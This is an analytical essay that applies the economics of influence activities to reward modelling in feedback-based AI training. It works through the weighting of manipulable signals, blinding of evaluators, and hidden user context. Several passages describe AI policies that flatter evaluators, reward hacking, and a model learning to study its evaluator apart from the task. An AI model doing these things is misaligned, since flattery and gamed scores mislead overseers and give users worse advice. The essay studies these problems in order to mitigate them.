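# The information cost of suppressing influence in feedback-based training

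## Why does protecting evaluators from influence cost information?

Developers train AI language models partly on feedback. A person or another model scores a model's responses, and training makes the kinds of response that score well more common. The model can pick up habits that raise its scores without helping users, such as flattery or unearned confidence. To prevent that, developers control what the scorer sees or may count. But the material they hide often includes facts the scorer needs to tell a good response from a bad one, which makes the scores less accurate. Economists who study firms worked out a version of this trade-off in the late 1980s, when they asked why companies adopt rules that seem to make their own decisions worse.

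### How training on feedback works

The best-known form of feedback-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, an evaluator reads two responses to a user's prompt and picks the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many such choices. Third, the first model, known as the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the responses that scored well. An evaluator is anyone or anything that scores a response, whether a human rater, a model that acts as judge, or the reward model itself.

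The reward model rests on a simple formula. Write x for the prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the score. In the standard version, the probability that an evaluator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead to about 88 percent. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting r until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The formula has no term for the evaluators' reasons, so r goes up for correct responses if evaluators chose them for being correct, and for confident-sounding responses if evaluators chose them for sounding confident.

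The score is therefore a stand-in for quality, and training hard against it exposes the difference. Lambert regards over-optimization, where the score keeps rising but the model stops getting better, as unavoidable in RLHF. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert reproduces, Bai and colleagues split a set of preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer appeared on the other. This test can detect quirks that one reward model picked up by accident, but it would miss a weakness that the raters share, because both halves of the data would reward flattery if all the raters enjoyed it.

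Influence enters through weaknesses of that shared kind. It means anything that raises a score without making the response better for the user, whether or not anyone intends it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents a case. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and among other changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively, though nobody had intended this. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when they should be corrected. But the clicks were also useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something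 went wrong. A developer who discards the clicks to stop the flattery also loses reports of real failures.

### Lobbying inside the firm

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts use the term "influence activities" for people's efforts to sway their organization's decisions for their own benefit. They study firms whose managers have discretion over promotions, budgets and assignments. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) traced the behaviour to a gap in employment contracts. When changing jobs is costly, contracts usually don't compensate workers for the effects of decisions managers make after hiring them, so workers affected by these decisions spend valuable time trying to sway the managers.

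This would matter little to managers if neutral parties had the facts, but Milgrom and Roberts (1988, *American Journal of Sociology*) assume that only people with a personal stake in a decision have direct access to the information needed to make it. For example, a candidate for promotion knows best what she did last year, and a division head who wants the budget knows best whether the division's new product is any good.

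Milgrom and Roberts consider whether managers should ignore or punish lobbying in their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), and their answer depends on timing. Suppose a firm announces that it will promote its most productive worker. When the time comes to choose, the manager can see everyone's training and credentials and would rather promote whoever looks best qualified for the new post. Workers expect this, so they spend the year improving their credentials at the expense of their work. It is sensible for the manager to use the information once it exists, but workers have a reason to produce it because they expect the manager to use it.

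Promotion by seniority prevents workers from influencing who gets promoted, because they can't change the date they joined. Powell (2012) explains in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices* that such a rule may promote people who are less talented or fit the post badly, but it gives workers little reason to flatter their boss. Closed-door policies similarly stop staff from lobbying managers, but make it harder to run continuous-improvement schemes in which staff tell managers what is going wrong.

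A firm can also shield one decision from employees' influence so that it can keep using their information in others. Milgrom and Roberts point to Japanese companies, which combined promotion largely by seniority with small pay gaps within each age group and lifetime employment for key decision makers. Employees had less to gain from slanting what they told management, so the companies could involve them widely in decisions. The companies lost some information about who deserved promotion but still got a great deal of information about other matters.

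Milgrom and Roberts count several kinds of loss as influence costs. Employees waste time, and managers decide badly on slanted or incomplete reports. The firm also defends itself with policies that would be inefficient if nobody lobbied. Under these policies, weaker candidates land in key positions, good investments go unmade, and managers make bad decisions because they have cut themselves off from information that employees have. In general, the authority to make helpful interventions also allows harmful ones, so an owner who restricts it will forgo some interventions that would have been worth making.

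Some restrictions do more harm than others. Milgrom argues that an efficient organization limits discretion especially where a decision matters a lot to the employees and little to the organization. For example, employees will lobby hard for the office with the window, but the firm loses almost nothing by drawing lots for it.

For a long time the theory had little direct evidence, partly because lobbying is hard to observe. *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with about 3,700 junior civil servants in two Chinese provinces. Each worked under two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader, and the researchers randomly chose one to do the year's evaluation. Some civil servants learned who it was at the start of the year, and the others learned only at the end. On a seven-point scale, evaluators whose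 identity was known scored the civil servants 0.22 points higher than the other supervisor did. When the evaluator's identity was hidden, the gap was 0.02. The civil servants' colleagues also rated their work higher when the identity was hidden, at 5.34 against 5.12.

In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) found that employees influenced their evaluators partly through flattery and partly by shifting real work towards tasks the evaluator cared about and could see. The experiment is good evidence that influence activities exist and crowd out other work. It is weaker evidence on how much information is lost by defending against them, because the researchers hid the evaluator's identity from the employee and left the evaluator's own information untouched, whereas most of the remedies developers use hide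 things from the evaluator.

### From the firm to the training run

In a training run, the developer is like the owner and sets the rules under which others decide. The evaluator is like the manager, and the policy is like the employee. The policy's response is both its work and its means of persuasion, since the same text can answer the user and give the evaluator reasons to think the answer is good. Users also have a stake in the outcome. They supply the facts that a good answer depends on, but they may also want to hear that they were right.

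The comparison is useful because evaluators in feedback-based training face the same central difficulty. To judge whether advice suits a particular person, they have to learn about that person from the conversation. When they cannot work out a hard answer alone, they have to rely on the explanation in the response. They depend on these sources because no neutral party is available to give them the same facts.

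The analogy fails in several places, though, and the most important concerns intent. Milgrom and Roberts's employee guesses what the manager will do and acts on the guess. A policy can influence evaluators without such foresight, because training strengthens whichever of its varied responses scored well. If a few responses happen to praise the user's plan, and evaluators like those slightly better, praise will spread through later responses even though nothing in the system aimed at it. A developer therefore cannot conclude that influence is absent just because the policy isn't scheming.

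Influence also does a different kind of damage in training than in a firm. In a firm, much of the loss is working time. Powell's model goes furthest in this direction: the manager allows for the expected lobbying, so decisions are no worse and the only loss is the effort put into persuasion. A policy has no other duties to neglect, so the damage is to the reward signal and, through it, to everything the policy learns. An evaluator cannot count on making the right allowance, either. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which knows that the military has reasons to slant its budget requests but still cannot separate rivalry between the services and personal ambition from real concern for national security. A reward model is in a worse position than Congress because the developer fits it to past responses and the policy keeps changing afterwards.

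A developer can make a more binding commitment than the owner of a firm can. A manager who has promised to ignore credentials can later break that promise. If a developer deletes a sentence before scoring, or freezes a reward model that gives it little weight, the commitment holds for the whole run. The developer must still choose how much weight to commit to, a question economists have since modelled formally.

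The user has no close counterpart in the promotion story. Someone who asks for advice rarely gains by lying about their own job or savings. A developer who hides those facts from the evaluator is usually trying to stop the policy from exploiting them, but the restriction also keeps the evaluator from learning what the user honestly reported.

### Four channels and three remedies

A channel is one kind of material that an evaluator may see. The four channels are the user's circumstances, preferences and opinions, and the response's own arguments. Insulation is any measure that reduces how much a channel can change the score, from lowering its weight to removing it completely. The information cost of insulation is the resulting loss of accuracy in the reward signal.

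Developers have three main ways to insulate evaluators from influence. One is blinding, which withholds facts about the user, or the user's opinions, from the evaluator. The policy may still have this information when it generates a response, but it gets no reward for using it well.

A rubric is a list of criteria that the evaluator must apply, fixed before scoring. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some items are hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, while others are looser principles about clarity and interest. A rubric appeals for much the same reason as a seniority rule, since no response can lead the evaluator to add a criterion to the list. Milgrom and Roberts observe that people have little reason to fight over a rule settled long before anyone can tell whom it will favour,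 and the same holds for criteria written before the responses.

Redaction removes or rewrites parts of a response or conversation before scoring. It overlaps with blinding, because a developer who cuts the user's opinion out of the transcript has done both.

These remedies correspond roughly to two of the methods that Milgrom and Roberts describe for firms, which can limit access to decision makers or change the criteria for decisions. The remaining method is to pay people directly to spend their effort elsewhere, and they show that an efficient firm uses it only as a last resort. That ranking has no clear equivalent in training. An employee's wage is separate from the manager's decision, but a policy's only reward is its score, so any change in what evaluators see or count also changes that reward.

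An example helps distinguish the channels. A user has $10,000 in savings and a $10,000 loan at 6 percent interest, and asks whether to repay the loan or invest in shares. The user has an insecure job, dislikes owing money and believes that markets will not fall. The policy's response recommends keeping several months of living costs in cash and putting the rest towards the loan, and gives a reason.

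| Channel | Sentence | How it can inform an evaluator | How it can mislead an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | "My contract ends in March and they may not renew it." | Someone who loses a salary needs cash quickly and may have to sell shares at a bad moment. | A response can mention the contract with sympathy, look tailored, and still give stock advice. |
| Preferences | "I hate owing money." | Where the options are close, it tips the balance towards repayment. | A response can use it to justify emptying the savings account, which pleases the user now and leaves no reserve. |
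| Opinions | "Markets aren't going to fall anyway." | It reveals a mistaken certainty that a good answer should correct. | An evaluator who shares the belief, or who likes agreement, may reward a response for endorsing it. |
| The response's arguments | "Repaying a 6 percent loan earns you a certain 6 percent." | It supplies a step that the evaluator may not have thought of and can check. | A false step in the same confident tone, such as "shares always recover within a year", can win over an evaluator who knows little about markets. |

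Now suppose the developer shows the evaluator only the user's question and the sums involved. The reward model's x is now shorter, and it is the same for the contract worker and a tenured professor with the same loan, so any given response must receive the same score for both. If most people who ask the question have steady jobs, the evaluator may well prefer advice to invest. Training then pushes the policy towards giving that advice to the contract worker too, even though the policy could see the sentence about March.

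Some of these sentences could belong to more than one category. "I hate owing money" may express a taste, or it may rest on a belief that all debt is ruinous, which would make it an opinion that a good adviser might question. The remark about markets is a poor guide to markets, but it is decent evidence that this user has made no plans for a loss, which is a fact about the user's circumstances. A developer who wants to remove opinions and keep facts has to sort such sentences, and each mistake either lets influence through or discards information.

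Milgrom's advice about where to limit discretion suggests a rough order for deciding what to hide from evaluators. If evaluators do favour agreement, the opinion about markets is the natural thing to hide first, because an evaluator who never reads it can still judge whether the response treats the risk of a fall properly. The sentence about the contract would come last, because the right answer depends heavily on it and it offers little opportunity for flattery. The response's arguments are harder to place, because a sentence that persuades the evaluator may also show why the advice is right.

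## How much weight should a signal get if it can be manipulated?

A developer who distrusts a channel can reduce its weight in the score without removing it entirely. Economists have worked out how the best weight falls as the scope for influence grows. They start from a case without manipulation, where any signal that carries new information should get some weight.

### The benchmark without manipulation

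Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved this for employment contracts. An employer cannot see how hard a worker tries, only an outcome that depends on both effort and luck. The employer may also see a second signal, such as a supervisor's report. Write a for effort, x for the outcome and y for the signal. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

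f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

If effort a appears only in the factor that contains the outcome x alone, someone who knows x learns nothing more about a from the signal y. In every other case the signal is informative, and the employer can write a contract that uses it and leaves both sides better off. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

Holmstrom gives the example of a repairer whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. Some breakdowns begin in parts the repairer can't control. If both sides can see which part failed, the best contract pays more for the same running time when the fault was outside the repairer's control.

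The principle holds even for very noisy signals, provided they cost nothing to collect and use. Tying pay to a noisy signal makes pay riskier, but the employer can attach a very small bonus to it, and as the bonus shrinks, the burden of risk shrinks faster than the incentive. Even casual supervision is therefore worth something. Holmstrom notes that the result may fail if the employer can choose only among simple contracts, such as linear ones. A later paper, *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, relaxes a technical assumption in the proof and finds that a suitably informative signal still has value except in cases that depend on exact parameter values.

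If Holmstrom's principle held in training, a developer would lose information about quality by hiding any channel, unless the rest of the transcript already provided the same information. But Holmstrom's worker can change the signal only by changing effort, which is what the employer wants to learn about, whereas a policy can often raise its score without improving its answer.

### When it pays to close the door

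Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, studies two managers who have to live with each other's decisions. In one of the paper's examples, a manager who makes a product's components wants the marketing to stress durability, and a manager further down the chain wants it to stress novelty. Suppose the second manager decides. The first can try to sway the decision by, say, rewording the questions in a focus group. Both managers then see

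signal = true state + influence + noise

where the true state is what customers really want. The deciding manager begins with a best guess and moves it part of the way towards the signal. If V is the variance of the true state around that guess, and N is the variance of the noise, the best fraction to move is w = V / (V + N). This is the signal's weight. It is close to 1 when the signal is accurate and the manager knows little beforehand.

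The other manager chooses how much influence to exert before either of them sees the signal, and each extra unit takes more valuable time than the last. The chosen amount is

influence = n × a × D × w

Here n is the number of decisions the other side controls, a is how much the influencer cares about them (the stakes), and D is how far apart the two managers' preferred decisions are. An extra unit of influence moves each decision by w. This benefits an influencer more if they care more about the decisions or start further from their preferred decision.

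In equilibrium, when each manager correctly anticipates the other, this kind of influence wastes effort but misleads no one. The deciding manager can calculate the same product and subtract it from the signal. The influencing manager still has a reason to continue, because the deciding manager would subtract that amount anyway, making an honest signal look too low. Powell assumes that influence shifts the signal by a predictable amount and never makes it noisier. Powell acknowledges that this excludes the situation Milgrom and Roberts had in mind, where the information is too complex for anyone to disentangle.

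Under a closed-door policy no signal arrives, so nobody tries to influence it, and the manager decides on prior knowledge alone. Let S be the sum of the two managers' stakes, and suppose one manager makes both decisions. In Powell's formulas, an open door costs 2a²D²w² in wasted effort, and closing it sacrifices accuracy worth SwV. The closed door therefore wins when

w > SV / (2a²D²)

Closing is attractive if the influencer cares a lot, the two sides disagree strongly and the manager already knows most of what matters. A more accurate signal also strengthens the case for closing, because the manager would rely on it more, which would attract more influence.

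In an appendix to the paper, the firm closes some lines of communication and keeps others open, which the model represents as extra noise in the signal. The manager gives the noisier signal less weight, and influence falls in proportion. Because the effort wasted on influence depends on the square of that influence, halving the weight loses half the value of the information but cuts the wasted effort by three quarters.

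The table applies these formulas to an invented case in which each manager's stakes are 1, the disagreement is 1, V is 0.5 and N is 0.125. It leaves out costs that are the same under every policy.

| Door | Weight on the signal | Cost of poor information | Cost of influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Partly closed | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Closed | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

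A firm that could only give the signal its ordinary weight or ignore it would ignore it here, but it would do better to add noise until the weight fell to 0.25. In general, the best weight is SV / (4a²D²), or the signal's ordinary weight if that is lower. This is always above zero, so in Powell's model a firm that can choose how much noise to add never does best by ignoring the signal entirely.

The rule works only if the firm can commit to it. Once the lobbying has stopped, both managers would gain by opening the door at the last minute, which is the same temptation faced by the firm that promised to promote its most productive worker. Powell lists ways organizations commit themselves: executives fill their diaries, move their offices away from the people who want their attention, leave decisions to people who follow the rules strictly, or decide before the useful information arrives.

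Such rules are also hard to judge from outside. In the model, firms with more internal disagreement suffer more lobbying, which makes them perform worse and gives them more reason to close the door. An observer would find that closed-door firms do badly and might blame the policy, although opening the door would make those firms do even worse. A comparison of heavily and lightly insulated training runs could mislead in the same way if developers insulate most where influence is worst.

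Powell's assumptions leave out the main damage in training, which is to the accuracy of the scores.

### Why heavier weight makes data less informative

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) study a decision maker who cannot tell how much influence to subtract, because people differ in their ability to game the system. In one of their examples, a search engine must rank websites by usefulness based only on their text and metadata, which owners can adjust to rise in the rankings. Some owners are much better at this than others, or more willing to do it. A high-scoring site may therefore be a good one or a mediocre one with a skilled owner.

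Write η for a site's true quality, γ for its owner's gaming ability and β for the weight that the search engine puts on the data. The data and the resulting ranking score are

x = η + mβγ

y = βx + β₀

The number m measures how easy the data are to manipulate, and β₀ is a constant the search engine can set freely. When β = 0, nobody has a reason to manipulate the data, so x equals true quality. As β rises, everyone manipulates more, and those who are skilled at it gain a larger advantage over the rest.

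The search engine wants y to be as close as possible to η. If it chooses β₀ well, the constant cancels the average amount of gaming, just as Powell's manager subtracts the influence that the other side is expected to exert. Two sources of error remain. The score passes on only a fraction β of the real differences in quality, and it picks up mβ² times the differences in gaming ability. When quality and gaming ability are independent, the variances of these errors add up. In units of Var(η), the average squared error is

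loss = (1 − β)² + kβ⁴, where k = m²Var(γ) / Var(η)

(Frankel and Kartik use k for the square root of this quantity.) The weight enters the gaming term twice, because a heavier weight causes more gaming and also increases the effect of that gaming on the score. This gives β², which becomes β⁴ when the error is squared. If all owners were equally good at gaming, k would be zero and the search engine could rely fully on the data.

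Frankel and Kartik work through the case k = 1. They split the loss into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain even if the search engine made the best linear use of the data it has. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using them in some other way. Their formulas give the following values.

| Choice of weight | β | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
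| Total neglect | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Committed optimum | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Self-consistent weight | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Full trust | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A naive designer studies the data before anyone has a reason to game them, finds that x equals η, and trusts the signal fully by setting β = 1. Site owners respond by gaming it, and the ranking becomes no better than one that gives every site the same score.

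A designer who notices the change might gather new data and estimate the weight again. The best weight for data produced under β = 1 is 0.5. At that weight owners game less, so the next estimate is 0.8, and the one after that is about 0.61. The estimates swing back and forth and settle at 0.68, which is the best weight for the data produced under it. Frankel and Kartik call this self-consistent weight a fixed point.

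A designer who can commit does better with a weight of 0.59. At 0.68, the designer is already making the best linear use of the data, so a small cut in the weight adds almost no misallocation, but it immediately reduces gaming and makes the data more informative. Lowering the weight is worthwhile until the misallocation added by a further cut cancels the gain.

The designer will then be tempted to break the commitment. The data gathered at a weight of 0.59 are cleaner, so anyone who analysed them afresh would recommend a weight of about 0.74. If the designer raised the weight to that level, owners would game more and the data would get worse again. Frankel and Kartik describe the optimal policy as a commitment to underuse data.

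In this example, moving from either extreme to the self-consistent weight cuts the loss by more than two thirds. Committing to a lower weight then reduces it by only about 9 percent, from 0.32 to 0.29. The committed weight is also only moderately lower, at least about 79 percent of the self-consistent weight however easy the data are to game, as long as quality and gaming ability are independent. The model supports giving suspect information less weight than it seems to deserve, which is much milder than removing it.

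### When should the weight be zero?

In this model, ignoring the signal completely is never the best choice, because a signal with very little weight is hardly worth gaming and so is barely distorted. Raising the weight from zero to a small β reduces the first term of the loss by about 2β and adds only kβ⁴. With k = 1, a weight of 0.1 lowers the loss from 1.00 to about 0.81, of which gaming contributes only 0.0001.

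Even a very manipulable signal keeps some value, as the same formula shows for other values of k:

| k | Best committed weight | Loss at that weight | Loss under full trust | Loss under total neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 100 | 1 |

At k = 100, trusting the signal fully is a hundred times worse than ignoring it, but giving it a weight of 0.16 removes almost a quarter of the error. When several signals are available, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. For example, if the length of someone's credit history is harder to change than how much of their credit they are using now, a credit score should give more weight to the first and less to the second.

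Removal can still be right when a developer must either trust a signal fully or ignore it. The loss is k with full trust and 1 with neglect, so ignoring the signal is better whenever k is greater than 1. Deleting a sentence from a transcript is this kind of choice, since the evaluator either reads it or doesn't. A developer could create a middle option by averaging the scores of evaluators who saw the sentence with those of evaluators who did not. In slides from 2020, Frankel and Kartik say that nonlinear rules typically do better than the linear ones they study, though linear rules are easier to verify and commit to.

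An evaluator who cannot discount what they read creates a similar problem. A human rater who sees that the user expects markets to keep rising can't decide to be affected by it at a weight of exactly 0.59. Suppose the rater gives a channel a fixed weight of w whenever it is visible. Hiding it then reduces the loss if

k > (2 − w) / w³

The threshold is k = 1 for a rater who trusts the channel fully and k = 12 for one who gives it half weight. The case for blinding therefore depends heavily on how much the rater trusts the channel, as well as on how easily the policy can exploit it.

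The model's β₀ term subtracts the average amount of gaming, but an evaluator might not. The average then adds to the loss along with the variation, and k becomes m² × (Var(γ) + mean(γ)²) / Var(η). This lowers the best weight, but not to zero. Failing to subtract the average matters less when evaluators compare two responses to the same prompt, because flattery that raises both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them.

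A government that decides who qualifies for a benefit may care about the time people spend making themselves look eligible, as well as about the accuracy of its scores. Frankel and Kartik point out that such concerns call for a still lower weight. But in their model, the burden of the effort people put into gaming is proportional to β², which is tiny when β is small, so on its own it cannot justify a weight of zero either.

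Two other kinds of harm can justify removing the channel. One is a fixed harm that arises as soon as the channel is open, such as the risk of exposing private facts to human raters. With k = 1, opening the channel at the best weight reduces the loss by 0.71, so removal is better if the fixed harm exceeds 0.71. With k = 100, the threshold is only 0.23. The other harm grows in direct proportion to the weight. If it adds at least 2 units of loss per unit of weight, even the smallest positive weight has no net benefit.

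Training could produce harm of this sort if a policy learns a bad habit from one channel and applies it elsewhere. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), recent experiments suggest that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as something to study separately from the task. If the habit appears as soon as influence earns any reward, lowering the signal's weight would not reduce the harm much, which strengthens the case for removing the signal. If the habit fades as the reward for influence shrinks, keeping the signal at a small weight could still be better.

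### Which assumptions hold for a trained policy?

The commitment assumption fits training well because a developer can fix the weight for a whole run. The policy also responds only to that developer's reward signal, so the chosen weight shapes its behaviour. Frankel and Kartik contrast a designer in this position with one of many colleges competing for students. Students will prepare for the admissions test whatever that college does, so it has little to gain from underusing the results.

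The developer can still lose the benefit of commitment by updating the reward model in the usual way. A reward model fitted to responses from before training resembles the naive designer's rule, because nothing has yet pushed those responses towards high scores. The developer might then repeatedly collect preferences on the new policy's responses, refit the reward model and train again. Each refit corrects for the influence that has appeared so far, but the process leads towards the self-consistent weight. To reach the committed optimum, the developer has to keep the weight below the value that best fits the latest data.

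Website owners game deliberately, which a policy need not do, but a standard idealization of training has a similar effect. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the developer as a principal who sets the reward first and the language model as an agent that responds to it. The model's response is subject to entropy regularization, which stops it from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the result of training as

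π(z) ∝ π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/λ)

where π₀(z) is the probability of response z before training, r(z) is its reward, and a smaller λ means stronger optimization pressure.

This formula can produce the proportional response that Frankel and Kartik assume. If the amount of flattery in the responses of one kind that a policy might write to a prompt follows a bell curve with variance v, and the reward gives flattery a weight of β, training raises the average amount of flattery by βv/λ. The variance differs between kinds of response, because a detailed discussion of the user's plan leaves more room for praise than a short calculation does. It therefore corresponds to gaming ability, and 1/λ corresponds to m. If v were the same for every kind of response, the increase would cancel out of comparisons between them, and flattery would mislead nobody, as in Powell's model.

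The right weight therefore depends on how hard the developer trains. Halving λ doubles m and quadruples k, so if k was 1, the best committed weight drops from 0.59 to 0.42. A weight that works in a short, cautious training run may be too high for a longer or more aggressive one.

The proportional response fails when influence comes from a rare trick. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible responses. Before training, the policy produces the first two 49 percent of the time each and the third 2 percent of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward puts a weight of 0.6 on acceptability and 0.4 on a spurious feature, and the third response gets the highest reward despite being the least acceptable.

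Suppose the spurious feature is worth 1 for the third response and 0 for the others. Average acceptability is 0.74 before training. With λ = 0.1 it rises to 0.82, because training mostly shifts probability from the second response to the first. With λ = 0.02 the policy gives the third response 86 percent of the time, and average acceptability falls to 0.47. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier experiments that show the same pattern in real training runs, where true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. The peak depended on the size of the reward model, the amount of preference data and the strength of the penalty for moving away.

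In the three-response example, reducing the spurious weight from 0.4 to anything below one third gives the best response the highest reward again. The policy would then end up favouring that response however hard the developer trained. A small weight is enough here because the trick can add only a limited amount to the reward. If a policy could keep gaining reward by adding more flattery, sufficient pressure would overcome any fixed weight. Similarly, in Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight approaches zero as k grows without limit.

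Their simple formula also assumes that quality and gaming ability are independent, which may not be true. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. Similarly, a policy could flatter most when its answers are worst. This kind of correlation can make commitment much more valuable. In the most extreme case they describe, the self-consistent weight is hardly more accurate than ignoring the signal entirely, while the committed optimum is almost perfectly accurate.

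When the signal is the response's arguments, the most doubtful assumption is that gaming ability has no value of its own. Users often have to be persuaded to take good advice, so the developer partly wants skill at explaining it. Frankel and Kartik consider a designer who cares about both traits and gives gaming ability a share κ of the total importance. With m = 1 and the two traits independent, the best committed weight is lower than the self-consistent one only when κ is below about 0.38. Above that, the designer should rely on the data more heavily than the self-consistent rule does, because stronger incentives reveal who has the skill. A developer who treats all persuasive ability as manipulation could therefore underweight arguments that deserve extra weight.

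## What is lost when evaluators do not know who the user is?

The best weight for a channel depends partly on how much evaluators learn from it. Researchers have begun to measure how much evaluators learn from the user's circumstances and preferences, mostly by giving an evaluator the same responses with and without a description of the user. Voting theory helps explain what results they should expect.

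### One score for everybody

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. A user's income becomes hidden context when a developer deletes it from the prompt. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, and poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

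Suppose that 80 percent of users are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit when a response includes a paragraph on the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 10 units. Four out of five raters then vote against the paragraph. A reward model without income data fits these votes by scoring the response without the paragraph about 1.39 points higher for every user.

| What the policy learns to do | Average benefit per user |
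|---|---|
| Mention the grant only to low-income users | 2.0 |
| Mention it to everybody | 1.2 |
| Mention it to nobody | 0 |

Blinding the reward model to the user's identity loses 2.0 units here. Any rule that gives everyone the same answer loses at least 0.8 units. The other 1.2 are lost because a comparison records which response a rater prefers, but not how much the difference matters to them.

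More data of the same kind would not help. If the poorer students gained only 2 units from the paragraph, the votes would be the same, but leaving it out would be the better single answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Instead, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule. The Borda count of response a is

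B(a) = the average, over the other responses b, of P(a over b)

where P(a over b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted score r(a) exceeds r(b) exactly when B(a) exceeds B(b), provided that the developer compares every pair equally often.

This rule can also let a minority override a majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters have steady jobs and think someone with spare savings should invest first, repay a loan second and hold cash last. The other 40 percent would repay the loan first, hold cash second and invest last. Investing beats each alternative with 60 percent of the votes, so its Borda count is 0.6. Repayment gets 40 percent against investing and 100 percent against cash, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks repayment first, although most raters prefer investing. Investing would have won if the developer had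 left out the cash response.

Pooling votes this way also gives raters a new way to exert influence. Those who favour investing could get their way by pretending to prefer cash to repayment. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences whenever a reward model combines the choices of people who disagree.

Hidden context does little damage if it adds independent random noise with the same spread to the value of every response, because the fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. A rater's passing lapses of attention might work like this. A user's income does not, because it changes the value of a paragraph on grants far more than that of a paragraph on essay deadlines.

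A developer can also look for signs that a reward model lacks relevant information. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Raters had judged half the pairs in the training data for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the data did not label which was which. The visible text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77 percent for the harmlessness half, but only 53 percent for the mixture. A wide range of scores suggests that raters were responding to something missing from the model's input, but it does not identify which users should get which answer.

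### Scoring for an average person

In the college example, the raters know their own incomes, and only the reward model lacks this information. But many raters judge responses on someone else's behalf. If a developer hides the user's circumstances from these raters too, they have to imagine a user, and their choices reflect whoever they imagined.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) measured how much this matters for the safety of advice. The researchers recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advising to invent client profiles of low, medium and high vulnerability, each covering 14 characteristics, including income, debt, family situation and health. They selected 72 profiles and wrote 48 questions based on Reddit posts. One question, for example, was how to choose between paying off debt and investing. They put the questions to GPT-5,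 Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any personal details.

OpenAI's o3 model rated how likely and how severe any harm would be and how well the response guarded against it, then gave an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It judged the responses once for a generic user and once with a client's profile. The table shows the range of average scores across the three models.

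| Client's vulnerability | Finance, no profile | Finance, with profile | Health, no profile | Health, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 |
| Medium | 4.6–5.0 | 4.4–4.9 | 5.0–5.1 | 4.0–4.5 |
| High | 4.6–5.0 | 2.9–3.2 | 5.0–5.1 | 2.8–3.0 |

For highly vulnerable clients, scores for the same responses fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For the least vulnerable clients, they rose a little. The blind judge's error therefore depends on who the user is, which the judge isn't told, so a developer can't fix it by subtracting a constant from every score.

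One of the invented clients is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. She asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The response tells her to weigh herself once or twice a week, measure her waist and cut her portions if the numbers do not change. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in her case, and the warning about disordered eating comes only at the end.

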